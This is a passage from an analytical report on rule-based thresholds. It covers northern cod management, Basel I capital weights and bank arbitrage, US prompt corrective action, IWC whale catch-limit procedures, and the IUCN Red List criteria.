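The minister's announcement attributed the decline mainly to "ecological factors", especially the cold water of 1991. In *Tensions in the communication of science advice on fish and fisheries*, Hutchings (2022) recalls testing this explanation with his colleague Ransom Myers after the closure. The surface water off St. John's had been unusually cold in 1991, but the water at depths of 50 metres or more had not. Cod had also lived through longer cold spells between the mid-19th and early 20th centuries without an obvious collapse. Hutchings and Myers concluded that overfishing was the main cause. A parliamentary committee later reached the same conclusion in the House of Commons' *Northern cod* and blamed the overfishing mainly on mismanagement.

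There is still a case for a natural cause. The Canadian Science Advisory Secretariat's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that natural mortality rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992 to 1994. A rate of 2.5 would kill about 92% of the fish in a year, even without fishing. Capelin, the small fish that cod depend on for food, collapsed in 1991. Cold water and hunger may well have finished off a stock that fishing had already depleted, and Hutchings also thinks a small stock would have been more vulnerable to such shocks.

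Separating natural deaths from fishing deaths is hard because models tend to count a death as natural if it is missing from the catch records. The 2026 model makes some allowance for unreported catches. Missing records also affect the argument over young fish. Baird and colleagues blamed the decline after 1984 on two very weak year classes, but Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997), in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, found no such failure in the research surveys of six Canadian cod stocks. They calculated that they would almost certainly have detected a drop of 20%. They attribute the apparent weakness to crews throwing back more small fish as fishing intensified. Virtual population analysis adds up recorded catches, so a year class that had mostly been discarded dead would look as if it had been weak from the start. They also found that young fish died at higher rates when fishing on adults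 was heavier, which is consistent with discarding but does not prove it.

Many fisheries scientists thought the chief lesson of the collapse was that catch rates can mislead. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?*, tested whether they were to blame by re-estimating the stock from the research surveys alone and by trying different relationships between catch rate and stock size. Using catch rates had inflated the estimates in some years, but Shelton found no evidence that the assumed relationship, the β in the formula above, was a significant factor in the collapse. This fits the sequence of events, since catch rates help explain why the quotas of the mid-1980s were too high, but by 1989 the assessors had largely corrected for them and the fleets were still taking twice the target catch.

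Hutchings and colleagues put more weight on the fact that the scientists worked inside a government department. Until the 1970s, most Canadian fisheries research came from an independent board, which the government dissolved in 1979 when it created DFO. Within DFO, CAFSAC gave managers a consensus, often a single estimate with little indication of its uncertainty. The public could not see the subcommittee reports behind it, and DFO withheld survey data even from its own scientists who were not part of the assessment.

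The most striking example is the forecast that accompanied the closure. A graph in the minister's press release showed the spawning stock growing more than sixfold in two years, to as much as 600,000 tons. That implied growth of 126% to 200% a year, while published estimates for northern cod ranged from 9% to 19%. The stock instead reached its low in 1995. Hutchings reports that DFO scientists criticized the projection at a meeting in Ottawa, where they learned that the minister already had the graph in his briefing material.

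DFO called the 1997 critique "science fiction". Some of the critique's strongest evidence, such as a reprimand for a scientist who told a newspaper that overfishing was to blame, dates from after the collapse, so it is better evidence of the department's habits than of what went wrong with the quotas of the 1980s. CAFSAC read Winters' memo and accepted much of it. The failure in 1986 was that nobody had to lower the quota when the committee found that its estimates had been too high for nine years.

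### The limit moves

*Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada* (Schijns, Froese and colleagues, 2021) reports that people still caught between 400 and 13,000 tons a year after the closure, mostly close to shore, and that this may have held back the recovery.

Schijns and colleagues reconstructed the stock from catch records going back to 1508, with a version of Schaefer's model in which a badly depleted stock grows more slowly. They estimate that the waters could once support about 6 million tons of cod, and that the 2019 stock was a few per cent of that. They also think that a catch of around 200,000 tons a year might have been sustainable in the 1980s, not far below the 230,000 to 270,000 that the fleets took. Much of this depends on their assumptions, including that the 2019 stock was between 1% and 20% of its original size.

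Their reconstruction is most useful for showing how the choice of starting date affects a limit. When they used only the years from 1970, their estimate of how much cod the waters could support fell from 6 million tons to 3 million. In Schaefer's model, the stock gives its maximum sustainable yield at half that level. A limit set at 40% of the biomass that gives this yield would be 1.2 million tons using the full record, but 600,000 using only the years from 1970. The difference could be chance, since the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap, or the ocean may now support fewer cod.

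DFO changed the limit reference point for northern cod in a new assessment framework that scientists approved in 2023. Under Canadian policy, a stock is in the critical zone below this limit, in the healthy zone above a higher line, and in the cautious zone between them. The old limit was about 790,000 tons of spawning fish, according to *Moving the Benchmark Won't Rebuild Northern Cod*, a fact sheet critical of the change. The new limit is 40% of the spawning stock that would give the maximum sustainable yield. That is about 238,000 tons, less than a third of the old limit, based on the ratios in the 2026 assessment.

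Lowering the limit immediately moved the stock out of the critical zone, and Canada reopened the commercial fishery in 2024 as a result, although the number of fish had barely changed. According to the 2026 assessment, the stock was stable from 2016 to 2024. The assessment's estimate of the spawning stock in 2024 is 338,000 tons, which is 43% of the old limit and 142% of the new one.

There is a reasonable argument for a lower limit, because if cod now die younger or grow more slowly, a limit from a more productive period may be out of reach even without fishing. But a limit that follows current conditions can also make a stock seem to improve when its condition is getting worse. Smaller fish, for instance, can reduce the biomass that the model associates with the maximum yield, and so reduce the limit. Cod have been getting lighter for their age since 2015. The DFO scientists acknowledge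 that successive downward revisions have made the stock's status improve more than the change in biomass would justify.

The stock's later move into the healthy zone had more to do with growth in the number of cod. Between 2024 and 2026 the estimated spawning stock grew by 60%, to 542,000 tons, and the scientists give it a 70% chance of being above the upper line, about 475,000 tons. The stock would still be well below the old limit. The scientists have also faced conflicting indices again. Anglers and crews are returning fewer tags from marked cod than expected, which implies lighter fishing than the catches and surveys do. The estimates kept shifting as new data came in, so the scientists left out all tagging data from 2020 onwards, and reported that they do not yet know why the returns fell.

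In June 2026 the government raised the commercial quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tons. *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (Fisheries and Oceans Canada [DFO], 2026) gives the total harvest rate as 12%. The president of the fish harvesters' union called the increase very sustainable in VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in ‘Healthy Zone’* (2026), while the conservation group Oceans North (2026) expressed concern about the stock's long-term future. In the assessment's closest scenario, with about 64,000 tons a year removed from all sources, the stock has a 44% chance of being smaller in 2029 than in 2026 and a 5% chance of being back in the critical zone. DFO has not yet defined a maximum removal rate for northern cod, so the stock has two thresholds but no set fishing rate once it crosses them.

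## Basel I and its crude risk weights, 1988–1999

In July 1988 the central banks and bank supervisors of twelve rich countries agreed that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted for risk. The agreement, now known as Basel I, set this threshold but left each country to decide how to treat a bank that fell below it. In 1991 the United States passed a law requiring regulators to take set actions when a bank's capital ratio fell to certain levels. The supervisors acknowledged in the agreement that the weights were rough.

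### How twelve countries agreed

Banks' capital ratios had been declining as they expanded abroad, and in 1982 several Latin American governments could no longer pay their debts. *Banking on the public* (Blom, 2011) describes how the crisis brought the US banking system to the brink of bankruptcy. The rescue required Congress to approve more money for the International Monetary Fund. Members did not want to be seen bailing out the banks, so they paired the money with a 1983 law that imposed a capital standard. Because the standard would raise costs for American banks but not for their foreign competitors, the law also directed the Federal Reserve to seek an international agreement.

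When the Fed's chairman, Paul Volcker, took the idea of a common capital standard to the Basel Committee in March 1984, it was "greeted with a yawn", an insider recalled. The Committee had already tried to agree on a common measure. To satisfy every member, it had allowed six tiers of capital and seven categories of asset, and no country had to change its rules. So the Americans negotiated separately with the British, whose system was similar, and the two reached a simpler agreement in January 1987. Other countries then joined the talks because they worried that their banks would lose access to New York and London.

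The hardest case was Japan, whose banks Western competitors feared. Japanese banks owned large blocks of shares that had risen far above their purchase price, and at home they could count 70% of the unrealized gain as capital. The Americans and British objected, and the three countries settled on 45%. Under that rule, a bank that had paid 20 for shares now worth 100 could count 36 of the 80 gain as capital. If the shares then fell to 60, the 36 would shrink to 18, probably at a time when the bank's borrowers were struggling too.

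The definition of capital involved several compromises. At least half of a bank's capital had to be core capital, or Tier 1, meaning shareholders' equity and published reserves. The rest could include hidden reserves, some provisions for loan losses and certain long-term debts, and each country could choose which of these to allow.

### Five weights and an 8% minimum

The required capital is 8% of the bank's risk-weighted assets:

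required capital = 0.08 × (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

Each A is the amount of one kind of asset, and each w is its risk weight. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) has only five weights: 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%. The 10% weight was mainly an option for claims on local public bodies. The table shows the capital a bank needed to hold against 100 of each of several assets.

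| Asset or promise, 100 | Weight | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loan to the government of an OECD country | 0% | 0 |
| Claim on a bank in an OECD country | 20% | 1.6 |
| Home mortgage | 50% | 4 |
| Loan to a strong company | 100% | 8 |
| Loan to a weak company | 100% | 8 |
| Five-year loan to a bank outside the OECD | 100% | 8 |
| Unused promise to lend to a company, two years | 50% of 100% | 4 |
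| Unused promise to lend to a company, under a year | 0% | 0 |

The Committee weighted assets by risk because a simpler, unweighted ratio would have required as much capital for a government bond as for a company loan, which discourages banks from holding safe assets. An unweighted ratio would also have made it harder to include guarantees and other promises that do not appear on the balance sheet. A bank with 200 in government bonds, 200 in claims on OECD banks, 300 in mortgages and 300 in company loans has risk-weighted assets of 490. It needs 39.2 of capital, just under 4% of its total assets.

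Some of the weights were based on evidence. Mortgages got 50% because they had a very low record of loss in most countries. Others were chosen for convenience, such as the lower weight for long-term loans to banks in countries that belonged to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Membership is a poor measure of whether a country's banks will repay. In a note to editors, *Outcome of the consultative process on proposals for international convergence*, the Committee called such a distinction "clearly defined, albeit arbitrary" and explained that banking associations in every G-10 country had asked for one. Countries outside the OECD had no seat at the negotiations. Under the 1988 text, a country that joined the OECD would have cut the weight on long-term loans to its banks from 100% to 20% without any change in the banks themselves.

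The weight for companies was cruder still. A lender charges a weak company more interest than a strong one because it is more likely to default, but both loans in the table need 8 of capital. The Committee admitted to "broad-brush judgements" and told banks not to use the weights for pricing. It also left out interest-rate risk and the danger of lending too much to one industry, and warned that capital ratios on their own could mislead.

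The Committee gave little explanation for the 8% minimum beyond consultations and preliminary testing. It phased the standard in over four and a half years. At first there was no formal minimum, but weaker banks were not supposed to let their ratios fall. The minimum became 7.25% at the end of 1990 and 8% at the end of 1992, with at least half in core capital. The Committee also tightened the definition of core capital in stages. Major banks in the participating countries already averaged 9.3% in 1988, so the threshold mostly put pressure on the weaker ones.

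### A fixed response in the United States

Between 1980 and 1994 more than 2,900 American banks and savings institutions closed or needed financial help, at a cost of almost $200 billion. Critics blamed regulators for letting weak banks carry on in the hope that they would recover. Deposit insurance made delay dangerous, because the owners of a nearly insolvent bank would keep the profits if a gamble succeeded, while the insurance fund would take most of the losses if it failed.

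The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, wanted a series of tripwires, the earliest of which would be triggered by unsafe practices at banks that still looked healthy. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991), a study of 72 troubled banks, had found that capital typically fell only after other problems appeared. The regulators objected that nobody could quantify everything examiners assess, especially the quality of management, and that they needed room for judgement.

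Congress relied mostly on capital, which a Senate report described as "a strong, objective measure of an institution in trouble". The 1991 law also called for numerical standards for earnings and asset quality, but Congress dropped that requirement in 1994 after concerns about the burden on banks, and regulators then issued general guidelines. The law's capital rules, known as prompt corrective action, sort banks into five categories. The figures below are from GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011).

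| Category | Total capital ratio | Tier 1 ratio | Leverage ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | Must file a capital plan, stop dividends and limit growth |
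| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Regulators restrict executives' pay and usually order the bank to raise capital |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | | Regulators generally close the bank within 90 days |

A bank moves down if it misses any one of the three ratios. The first two use the Basel risk weights. The leverage ratio does not, so a mistaken risk weight does not affect it.

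### What happened to capital ratios

Ten years after the accord, the Committee asked a working group whether it had worked. The group's report, *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999), reviewed more than 130 papers. The average risk-weighted capital ratio of major banks in the G-10 countries had risen from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. Ratios rose much more in countries that started near or below 8% than in those that started high.

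Banks can raise their capital ratio by adding capital or by cutting risk-weighted assets. The working group looked at 96 cases, covering twelve countries over eight years. Capital grew in 88 of them and risk-weighted assets grew in 73, so in most places banks were adding capital while they expanded. But American banks cut their risk-weighted assets between 1989 and 1991, which many people thought had worsened the economic slowdown. In Japan, the stock market's fall reduced bank capital through the 45% rule.

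Showing that the accord caused the increase is harder. Most studies assume that a bank moves part of the way each year towards a ratio it wants:

Y(t) − Y(t−1) = α(Y* − Y(t−1)) + u

Researchers model a bank's capital ratio as moving toward a target at some speed, with random error, and test whether banks near or below the minimum raise their ratios faster than others. They usually do. Aggarwal and Jacques found that in 1991–1993 undercapitalized American banks raised their ratios by two to eight percentage points a year more than well-capitalized banks. In Britain, Ediz, Michael and Perraudin found that banks close to their minimum raised their ratios by an extra 0.44 percentage points a quarter. A study of Swiss banks found a very small effect.

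None of these studies had a comparison group of similar banks without a capital rule. A bank with thin capital would face pressure from its investors anyway, and no one can observe the ratio it would have chosen on its own. Weak banks may also be in regions with weak economies. Jackson and colleagues therefore declined to say that the studies proved the rule had raised capital.

Basel I's capital rule and pressure from investors may have worked together. Once banks in different countries published a capital ratio calculated in roughly the same way, investors could see which ones were short of capital. The ratios were not fully comparable, because tax and accounting rules differed, and they became less comparable as banks learned to raise them without reducing their risk.

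### Keeping the risk and losing the weight

The simplest way around the rule is what bankers call cherry-picking. Suppose a bank has $100 million of company loans, half to strong companies and half to weak ones. Without the rule, it might choose to hold capital of 2% against the strong loans and 14% against the weak ones, or $8 million in all, the same amount the rule requires. If it replaces the strong loans with weak ones, it should hold $14 million, but the rule still requires $8 million and the bank's reported capital ratio does not change.

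A bank could also use a technique called remote origination to keep the risk of the strong loans while removing most of the capital requirement. Remote origination is a form of securitization, which means packaging loans and selling them to investors as securities. Ed Stevens explains the technique in the Cleveland Fed's *Economic Commentary* of March 2000 and cites work by David Jones, a member of the Committee's working group.

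A bank that lends $100 million to strong companies needs $8 million of capital. It can instead send the borrowers to a separate company, set up for the purpose, that makes the loans with money raised by selling short-term debt to investors. The investors want protection, so the bank guarantees the first $10 million of losses. Because the bank never owned the loans, the guarantee counts as a $10 million asset with a 100% risk weight, and the bank needs only $0.8 million of capital.

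The bank's exposure has hardly changed. If $4 million of the loans go bad, it loses $4 million either way, which is now five times the required capital. Investors lose money only if losses pass $10 million, which is very unlikely with strong companies. If the bank had made the loans first and then sold them with the same guarantee, it would have needed $10 million in capital, the full amount of the guarantee. The requirement for nearly the same risk could therefore be $10 million, $8 million or $0.8 million, depending on how the bank arranged the loans.

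The reported ratio improves as well. A bank with $64 million of capital and $800 million of risk-weighted assets is at the 8% minimum. Moving the $100 million of loans cuts its risk-weighted assets to $710 million and raises its ratio to 9%. It can then make another $90 million of company loans before it is back at the minimum.

By March 1998 the ten largest US bank holding companies had about $200 billion of non-mortgage securitizations outstanding, equal on average to more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. Banks had other reasons to securitize, including cheaper funding, so not all of this was regulatory arbitrage. Jackson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that, for some banks, arbitrage was undermining "the comparability and even the meaningfulness" of capital ratios.

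This makes rising ratios weaker evidence that banks had become safer. A bank could raise its ratio from 9.3% to 11.2% by adding a fifth to its capital, or by moving 17% of its risk-weighted assets off its books without adding any capital. Since capital grew in nearly all of the 96 cases, arbitrage cannot account for the whole increase. But outsiders could no longer tell from the ratio alone how much safer the largest American banks had become.

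The evidence that the accord made banks riskier overall is also thin. In theory, a flat weight encourages banks to swap safe loans for risky ones, but Jackson and colleagues found the few studies of this inconclusive because researchers had no good measure of a bank's risk. Regulators could have used such a measure in place of the weights.

The crude weights were probably better than waiting for good ones. The Committee's more accommodating scheme had changed nothing, while around 100 countries had adopted Basel I by 1999. The weakest banks likely held more capital as a result, at least at first. The bigger mistake was leaving the weights for loans to companies unchanged for so long after banks had found ways around them. The Committee added a charge for market risk in 1996 but did not propose replacing the credit weights until June 1999. By then, according to Stevens, people were describing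 the 1988 accord as "in tatters". The replacement, which let some banks use their own risk estimates, took until 2004 to agree.

### Prompt corrective action in the 2008 crisis

Prompt corrective action faced few difficulties in its first decade and a half. No insured bank failed between June 2004 and January 2007, and the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, later gave the rules some of the credit. Then the financial crisis arrived, and 569 banks fell below the minimum capital level between 2006 and September 2010, according to GAO. Of these, 270 failed, all at a cost to the insurance fund. Only 30 of the others were open, adequately capitalized and off the regulators' list of problem banks at the end of the period.

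American regulators largely did what the law required, but the capital indicator that triggered action moved too late. *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the Offices of Inspector General at the FDIC, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, found that regulators closed 105 of 117 critically undercapitalized banks within 90 days and the other 12 within 129 days. Federal regulators said the rules helped their state counterparts close banks despite pressure to wait. Canada's ministers had no such obligation to act when they set cod quotas at twice the target catch.

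A bank's reported capital falls when the bank records a loss, which can be long after a borrower has stopped paying. Suppose a bank has $1,000 million of loans to property developers and $100 million of capital. Its ratio is 10%, so it counts as well capitalized. If $60 million of the loans are worthless but the bank has not yet written them off, its true ratio is about 4.3%. An examiner who finds the losses can then move the bank from the top category to the fourth in one visit.

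The inspectors general reviewed 108 failed banks that had gone through prompt corrective action. Only 22 had passed through all three undercapitalized categories, and 20 had dropped straight from well or adequately capitalized to critically undercapitalized. Nearly all of the 45 national banks that failed between January 2008 and July 2010 had been comfortably above the well-capitalized line a year earlier. Banks also report their own figures, and 22% of the undercapitalized banks that the FDIC supervised had to amend their reports. Examiners prompted these corrections more often than the banks did.

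It is unclear whether the rules saved the fund any money. The median loss was 27.7% of assets at failed banks that had gone through the process and 29.1% at those that had not. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO found a saving of one to three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But only 25 of the failed banks had not gone through the process, and they were larger and tended to fail for lack of cash. The comparison also leaves out banks that raised capital early to stay clear of the thresholds, which FDIC officials considered part of the rules' benefit.

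*Fixing prompt corrective action* finds that losses were higher on average than before the 1991 law. The inspectors general saw the same pattern in preliminary figures. However, a sudden nationwide collapse in property values would have raised losses under any rule, and FDIC officials cautioned that the estimates could change.

Bad loans were a better warning sign. At the end of 2007, loans in or near default made up 3.2% of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1% at healthy banks. The gap was already visible in 2006, and in the 1990s researchers had identified bad loans as a predictor of bank failure. GAO recommended that regulators consider adding triggers based on measures like this. According to American Banker's *Clock's running out to fix prompt corrective action*, the Financial Stability Oversight Council disagreed with GAO's findings and wanted to give other reforms time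 to work first.

An earlier trigger would also have caught more banks that were going to survive. Failing banks received one of examiners' two worst ratings a median of 275 days before failure but became undercapitalized only 107 days before. But the inspectors general's figures imply that at most 28% of the 1,122 banks with those ratings had failed by the end of 2010, compared with 60% of the undercapitalized banks. Some of the survivors may have recovered because examiners stepped in, so not all of them were necessarily false alarms.

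## Rules written for poor data: whale catch limits and the IUCN Red List

American regulators could at least read a bank's capital ratio from its accounts, even if those were out of date. The scientists who advised on whaling in the 1970s had to estimate how many whales lived in an ocean, how many had lived there before whaling began, and how fast they bred. Their first trigger rule needed all three figures, and within a decade the scientists could not agree on them. The rule that replaced it needed much less data, as did the criteria that the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) adopted in 1994 for deciding which species are at risk of extinction.

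### The whaling procedure of 1975

Governments created the International Whaling Commission (IWC) in 1946 to conserve whales and keep the industry orderly. *International Management of Whales and Whaling* (Gambell, 1993) describes its early failures. The Commission set a single Antarctic quota in "blue whale units", in which one blue whale equalled two fin whales or six sei whales. Fleets raced each other for the largest share, and the whaling countries kept the quota far too high while the stocks visibly shrank. In 1972 a United Nations conference called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. The Commission responded in 1974 with a separate rule for each stock, which compared the number of whales with the level that would give the maximum sustainable yield (MSY).

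| Class | Stock compared with the MSY level | Catch limit |
|---|---|---|
| Initial management stock | More than 20% above | Usually up to 90% of the MSY |
| Sustained management stock | Between 10% below and 20% above | Up to 90% of the MSY, shrinking once the stock is below the MSY level |
| Protection stock | More than 10% below | Zero |

The rule had a margin for error and a line below which commercial whaling stopped, and northern cod had neither at the time. But the rule was very sensitive to its inputs. Suppose scientists think a stock once held 100,000 whales and now holds 57,000, and that its MSY is 2,000 a year. If the MSY level is 60% of the original number, the stock is 5% below that level. This is halfway through the band where the limit shrinks to zero, so whalers may take 900. Now suppose a new analysis changes only the estimate of the original stock. If the new estimate is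 106,000, the MSY level rises to 63,600 and the limit drops to zero, while an estimate of 95,000 doubles the limit to 1,800.

Real estimates were much less certain than that. Gambell reports that the yearly updates often made the limits swing widely, especially for stocks near the MSY level. By the early 1980s the IWC's Scientific Committee could hardly agree on a class or a limit for any stock outside the protection class. In 1982 the Commission voted to set all commercial limits to zero from the 1985/86 season, a decision usually called the moratorium.

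Uncertainty was only part of the reason for the moratorium. The IWC's *The 'moratorium'*, a page from its older website, also mentions "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling". *Evolution of the IWC Scientific Committee* (Goodman, 2017) puts much more weight on politics. Goodman, who has served on Japan's delegation, says that opponents of whaling recruited new member countries to reach the required three-quarters majority, and that the Scientific Committee never advised that conservation required a moratorium.

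Poor estimates caused less trouble when a stock was far from the threshold. In 1977 scientists thought that 600 to 2,000 bowhead whales remained off Alaska, out of 11,700 to 18,000 in 1850. Even the most optimistic combination of these wide ranges puts the stock at 17% of its 1850 size. The Scientific Committee found a clear case for stopping the hunt, and the Commission banned it that June. The argument that followed was about the Alaska Native communities who depended on the whales. The committee had been raising concerns since 1972, but the US government did not pass them on to the whalers until 1977. The whalers organized and persuaded the government to press for a small catch. The Commission later wrote a separate procedure for subsistence hunts, which in Gambell's account gave more weight to the communities' needs than to the state of the stock.

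### A catch limit that allows for ignorance

After 1982 the Scientific Committee set out to write a rule that could work with the data it had or was likely to get. Scientists working alone or in pairs developed five candidates. In 1991 the committee recommended Justin Cooke's, with a minority dissenting, and in 1994 the Commission accepted the complete version, known as the Revised Management Procedure.

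It uses the record of past catches and abundance estimates, each with its statistical error, from sighting surveys in which observers on ships count whales. It does not use catch rates, which had misled the cod assessors. A simple population model then finds the stock sizes and growth rates consistent with the catches and the survey estimates. Scientists no longer have to agree beforehand on the original abundance or the MSY.

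In Cooke's version, the catch limit for a given set of values is

limit = 3 × r × (D − 0.5) × P

where P is the current number of whales, D is that number as a share of the original stock, and r is the highest share of the stock that whalers could take each year indefinitely. If D is 0.5 or less, the limit is zero. With 30,000 whales and an r of 2%, whalers may take 540 if the stock is at 80% of its original size and 180 if it is at 60%. The old procedure went from a full catch to nothing as the stock fell by about six percentage points of its original size, while this one spreads the change over fifty. An error in D therefore does much less damage. The Commission later raised the cut-off to 54%, which is where the old protection line falls if the MSY level is 60%.

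Nobody knows the true values, so the procedure calculates the limit across the whole range of possible values, with the probability of each, and in Cooke's version takes the median. The limit therefore depends on how much scientists know. If they knew so little that D could equally well be anything from 0 to 100%, more than half of the possible values would give a limit of zero, so the median would be zero. Whalers get a catch only once surveys show that the stock is probably well above the cut-off.

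Under another rule, if more than ten years pass without a new survey, the limit drops each year by 20% of the average catch over the preceding ten years. A steady catch of 100 whales would fall to 80, then 60, and reach zero in the fifth year. Whalers who want to keep whaling therefore have a reason to support surveys. The northern cod quota created the opposite incentive, because it did not fall when the government left research on discarded fish undone.

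### Testing a rule by simulation

The committee chose among the five candidates by simulation. *Improvement of fishery-management advice through simulation testing of harvest algorithms* describes the method, using the whale procedure as its example. Testers simulate a stock, so they know its true size and growth rate. Each year the simulation produces data with random errors, the rule turns the data into a catch limit, and the simulated fleet takes the catch. At the end, testers check how many animals are left, how many the fleet caught and how much the limits varied. Protecting the stock competes with allowing a large catch, since a rule that allows no catch protects the stock but leaves the fleet with nothing.

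The whale trials each covered 100 years, and many were designed to violate the rule's assumptions. Hammond and Donovan list trials with errors in the catch records, errors in the abundance estimates and mistakes about how whale populations grow. In another type of trial, the number of whales the ocean can support falls by half over the century. A rule passes if the stock does reasonably well even when the estimates are wrong.

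The trials could not determine how cautious the rule should be. Scientists offered versions that would leave a typical simulated stock at 60%, 66% or 72% of its original size after a century, and the Commission chose 72%. IWC scientists have since used the 60% and 72% versions as benchmarks for variants of the rule proposed for particular oceans. They run 100 simulations with each benchmark and use the results to help judge whether a variant is acceptable, borderline or unacceptable.

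Simulation trials can also include only the errors that somebody thought of. In *Defining the appropriate 'Unit-To-Conserve' under the International Whaling Commission's Revised Management Procedure*, Martien, Gregovich and Punt point out that most of the original trials assumed a single population, or two that did not mix. None tried a range of mixing rates. If whales in one area breed mostly among themselves, a fleet can wipe out that group while the total for the ocean still looks healthy. A century may also be too short for a trial. In *A note on tuning the Catch Limit Algorithm for commercial baleen whaling*, Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder (2008) found that simulated stocks approach their final level so slowly that trials should run for 300 years.

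### A tested rule that the IWC does not use

The IWC has never used the revised procedure to set a commercial quota. When it accepted the procedure in IWC (1994), it left several matters for later, including arrangements to keep total catches within the limits. Members then argued for more than a decade over international observers, vessel tracking, DNA registers of killed whales, and who would pay. In 2005 Japan proposed a package that would also have ended the moratorium, which lost by 23 votes to 29. In 2006 the working group declared an impasse.

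The inspection dispute was about a legitimate concern, since even a good catch limit fails if whalers exceed it. But some members opposed commercial whaling at any limit, and better science could not change that. In 1997 the Commission told its scientists not to consider applying the procedure to Antarctic and other southern minke whales unless it asked them to. Goodman thought it highly unlikely that the committee's work would ever lead to quotas.

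Norway and Japan calculate their own national limits with versions of the algorithm, though both use the less cautious 60% setting. When Japan left the IWC and resumed commercial whaling in 2019, *Catch limits for western North Pacific sei, Bryde's and common minke whales*, by Japan's RMP Team, gave a limit of 174 sei whales, or 0.5% of an estimated stock of 34,718. The limit had fallen to 56 by the time of the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Report of a Panel Appointed to Review Research and Recommendations* (2024).

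The national limits have some of the weaknesses that the simulations did not cover. The 2024 panel accepted the sei and Bryde's whale limits but noted that they are based on the assumption that the whales mix fully across areas larger than Japan's own waters, where the fleet takes its whole catch. In 2019 another panel found that the minke limit depended heavily on whale numbers in the Sea of Okhotsk, where the latest survey was from 2003, according to the Fisheries Agency of Japan.

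Simulation testing has had more practical use in fisheries. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) adopted a tested procedure for bluefin tuna in 2022. When it amended the procedure a year later, ICCAT (2023) noted that members had often struggled to agree on quotas from scientific advice. ICCAT (2024) then adopted a procedure for North Atlantic swordfish, starting with the quotas for 2025 to 2027. According to ICCAT's *NSWO MSE*, an online summary of the tests, the swordfish rule uses just one number, a combined index of abundance, and usually keeps the catch steady. To qualify, a rule needed at least a 60% chance of keeping the stock in good condition without overfishing, and less than a 15% chance of letting it fall below its biomass limit. These procedures are too new for anyone to know whether the real stocks will behave like the simulated ones.

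### The five Red List criteria

IUCN began listing species at risk in the early 1960s, relying largely on experts' judgement. In 1987 it asked Georgina Mace, a British zoologist, to develop a more objective system. Mace and Russell Lande published a proposal in 1991 that defined each category by the chance of extinction within a given time. Nobody can calculate that chance for most species, so the version IUCN adopted in 1994 added simpler signs of danger, such as a rapid decline or a small range.

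The current Red List criteria date from 2001. The sixteenth version of the guidelines for applying them (IUCN, 2024) explains how assessors sort species into three threatened categories.

| Criterion | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically Endangered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Decline over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| A1. The same, if the causes are reversible, understood and over | 50% | 70% | 90% |
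| B. Total range, in km² | Under 20,000 | Under 5,000 | Under 100 |
| B. Area occupied within the range, in km² | Under 2,000 | Under 500 | Under 10 |
| C. Mature individuals in a declining population | Under 10,000 | Under 2,500 | Under 250 |
| D. Mature individuals, declining or not | Under 1,000 | Under 250 | Under 50 |
| E. Calculated chance of extinction | 10% in 100 years | 20% in 20 years or five generations | 50% in ten years or three generations |

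Criteria B and C have extra conditions. Under B, a small range counts only if there are at least two other signs of risk, such as continuing decline and severe fragmentation. A species can also qualify as Vulnerable under D if it lives in a tiny area that a single threat could quickly affect.

A species needs to meet only one criterion to be listed as threatened, and it goes into the highest category for which it qualifies. Assessors can therefore list a beetle because its forest is shrinking, even if nobody has counted the beetles. Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2026), in *Three decades of classifying threatened species*, compare this with emergency doctors, who treat a patient's worst symptom instead of averaging all of them. The disadvantage is that this rule produces more false alarms. If a safe species had a 10% chance of wrongly meeting each of four criteria, and the errors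 were independent, it would have a 34% chance of meeting at least one.

The guidelines also grade the evidence. A complete count is "observed", and a calculation from sample counts is "estimated". A population decline calculated from catch statistics is usually "inferred", because assessors must assume that hunters or fishers have not changed their effort or methods. A decline deduced from worsening habitat is "suspected". Criterion A accepts all four grades, but a population count under C or D must be at least estimated. If the evidence is too weak for a criterion, the species does not meet it, even if its numbers pass the threshold.

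Assessors give a best estimate and a range of plausible values, so a species may plausibly fit more than one category. They then choose one according to how much risk they will tolerate, and report the others. A species is Data Deficient only if the evidence would not support any sensible judgement. IUCN discourages the label because it may keep attention away from a species that needs help. If a species seems to live in a small area, or nobody has recorded it for a long time, assessors may be justified in calling it threatened. An AI developer who cannot rule out a dangerous capability faces much the same choice about how to classify a model.

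Red List assessors should move a species to a higher-risk category without delay, but to a lower one only after it has failed to meet the higher category's criteria for five years. They can correct a mistaken listing immediately. They must also record whether a change is "genuine". A rise in a population count from 150 to 400 is genuine if the animals bred, but not if it comes mainly from the discovery of another 200 animals. On this test, northern cod's exit from the critical zone after Canada lowered the limit would count as a revision of the criteria, not a genuine change.

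### One bird with uncertain data

Assessors had no full count of the Ethiopian Bush-crow, for example, but they had encounter rates (the number of birds observers met while searching), which fell by 80% between 1989 and 2003.

Assessors first grade the evidence, and Criterion A accepts both estimated and inferred declines. The decline is estimated if the encounter rate has a known relationship to the number of birds. If assessors must also assume that observers searched equally well in both years, the decline is closer to inferred.

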